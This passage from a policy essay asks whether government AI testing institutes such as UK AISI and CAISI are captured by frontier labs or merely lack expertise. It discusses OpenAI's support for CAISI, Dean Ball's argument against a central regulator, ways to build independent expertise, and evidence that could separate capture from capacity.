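There seems to be no public evidence that UK AISI delayed, softened or withheld a critical report to protect a lab. That is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders can't easily tell which tests it has run without publishing the results.

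Even if UK AISI did hold back, its staff's careers might not be the reason. METR admitted that wanting to keep its access to labs had affected its report on OpenAI's agents, and CAISI stopped publishing because the White House ordered it to. Removing all former lab employees from UK AISI would leave in place both the pressure to keep lab access and the pressure from government.

### Why OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI

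In June 2026, OpenAI asked for more funding and support for CAISI and proposed that the center, rather than the NSA, evaluate frontier models. Trump had just given the NSA a leading part in that work. *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reports that OpenAI executive Chris Lehane justified the proposal by saying that CAISI had "sophisticated testing" and a close relationship with both OpenAI and Anthropic. He also worried that companies wouldn't know how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA.

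Someone who believes the capacity argument can take a company's request for more CAISI funding at face value. CAISI employs scientists who have tested frontier models before, and more money would help it find more flaws. A company that wanted an incompetent tester would have little reason to ask for that funding.

Someone who believes the capture argument would point out that OpenAI prefers an agency that it knows well and that can't stop a release. A lab may want a skilled tester with no power over it, because the lab gets expert security advice and perhaps a useful endorsement, like the one Anthropic announced for its safeguards.

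OpenAI's request for money fits both explanations, so its position on CAISI's powers would be more informative. If it supported a law that let the center demand access to models and publish harsh results without a company's consent, its support would be hard to explain as an attempt at capture. Capture would become a more plausible explanation if OpenAI wanted a larger budget for the center but fought those powers. Another useful sign would be whether OpenAI still supports the center after a damaging report.

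### Dean Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball argued in April 2025 that a central AI regulator would be open to capture. He thought this could happen without corruption, through ordinary contact between officials and companies. In a technical field, the companies know much more than the regulator, and officials find it hard not to defer to them.

Ball was at least as concerned about other interest groups. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many others. If one agency could control AI, they would all have a reason to lobby it. They might ask it to require a licensed professional to review an AI system's work, for example, even where the review did little good. Ball thought elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

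This point is a useful correction, because the debate often treats labs as the only groups that could capture a regulator. It applies less to UK AISI and CAISI than to a real regulator. They can't restrict a product, so its rivals would gain little by capturing them.

Ball proposed that the government license several competing private bodies to certify AI companies. Participation would be voluntary, and companies that took part would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He drew on *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which argues that several private regulators would give government more sources of data and expertise. But *Regulatory Markets* also warns that private regulators, which sell their services to AI companies, might help those companies cheat. A government would therefore still need skilled staff to supervise the regulators.

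Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026, more than a year after he proposed limiting the legal liability of companies like it. He made the proposal while working for research and policy groups. OpenAI may have hired him partly because it liked his views, but the job is poor evidence that he held them for OpenAI's benefit. His claim that officials defer to better-informed companies should be judged on its evidence, and it also supports giving officials more expertise.

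### Other ways to get expertise

Wei and colleagues suggest paying regulators more, improving their working conditions and training, and giving researchers non-industry funding and computing power. Nobody has yet tested these proposals in AI policy.

Higher government pay would make lab jobs less tempting, but no government is likely to match the labs. Paying 100 technical staff $1 million each would cost about £75 million a year, more than UK AISI's entire budget of £66 million. Paying each of them £290,000, twice the top researcher salary it advertised in 2025, would cost £29 million. That might persuade more people to stay, but it would not change the assumptions they bring from their old jobs.

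Academics are an alternative, and the study of public comments suggests that they supply research that companies don't. But many depend on labs for funding or computing power. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a group of corporate critics at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and said that a large share had. Governments could still use academics more if they paid for academics' computing power and published their ties to companies, a disclosure the EU requires of its scientific panel.

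In-house training takes longer but produces experts who have never depended on a lab. It works best if an agency keeps its trainees for several years after they become useful. Otherwise, the government pays to train people the labs then hire.

Legal powers to demand information would reduce the pressure that METR described, because a tester who can require a lab to answer doesn't need to stay on good terms with it. Regulators would still need skilled staff who know what to ask and notice when an answer is incomplete. The European Commission already has such powers but has struggled to hire people to use them.

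Some critics would go further and separate government from industry altogether. Birhane and colleagues point to campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries that called for binding rules on contact between officials and companies. Strict separation is easier with tobacco, because a government can buy cigarettes and test them without the maker's help, which it can't do with an unreleased AI model. Requiring officials to record their meetings with labs would be easier to adopt, and would let the public see who had met whom.

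### Tests that could separate capture from capacity

The best design would copy the patent study and compare how testers treat their former or future employers with how they treat other labs. But a testing institute makes far fewer decisions than the patent office. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one among patent examiners, a researcher would need roughly 470 decisions about former or future employers and 470 about other labs. An institute that judged 20 models a year would take 47 years to make that many.

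Governments can use other tests that need fewer cases:

| What to observe | Result that suggests capacity | Result that suggests capture |
|---|---|---|
| A second team with no ties to the lab repeats some tests | It finds about the same flaws | It finds more flaws, or rates them as more serious |
| Time between finishing a test and publishing it | Good and bad results take equally long | Results that embarrass a lab take longer or never appear |
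| Which risks the institute studies | It finds dangers that labs had overlooked | It mostly repeats the labs' own lists |
| What happens after a lab objects to a report | Later reports are just as critical | Later reports become milder |
| Which testers the labs hire | They hire people who exposed serious flaws | They hire people who were gentle with them |

None of these results would be conclusive alone. A report might appear late because it contains details that could help an attacker. Reports might be milder because a lab threatened to withdraw access, which wouldn't be the fault of the institute's staff. Comparing teams that have many lab recruits with teams that have few would help separate these explanations, though governments may give the recruits the hardest work.

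Most of these comparisons require a record of every test, including those the institute never publishes. A government could keep a register that lists the date of each test, the model, the testers' previous employers and the reason for any delay. It could publish the dates and withhold technical details. An auditor with security clearance could check the rest, preferably one who reports to Congress or Parliament and does not depend on the labs' goodwill.
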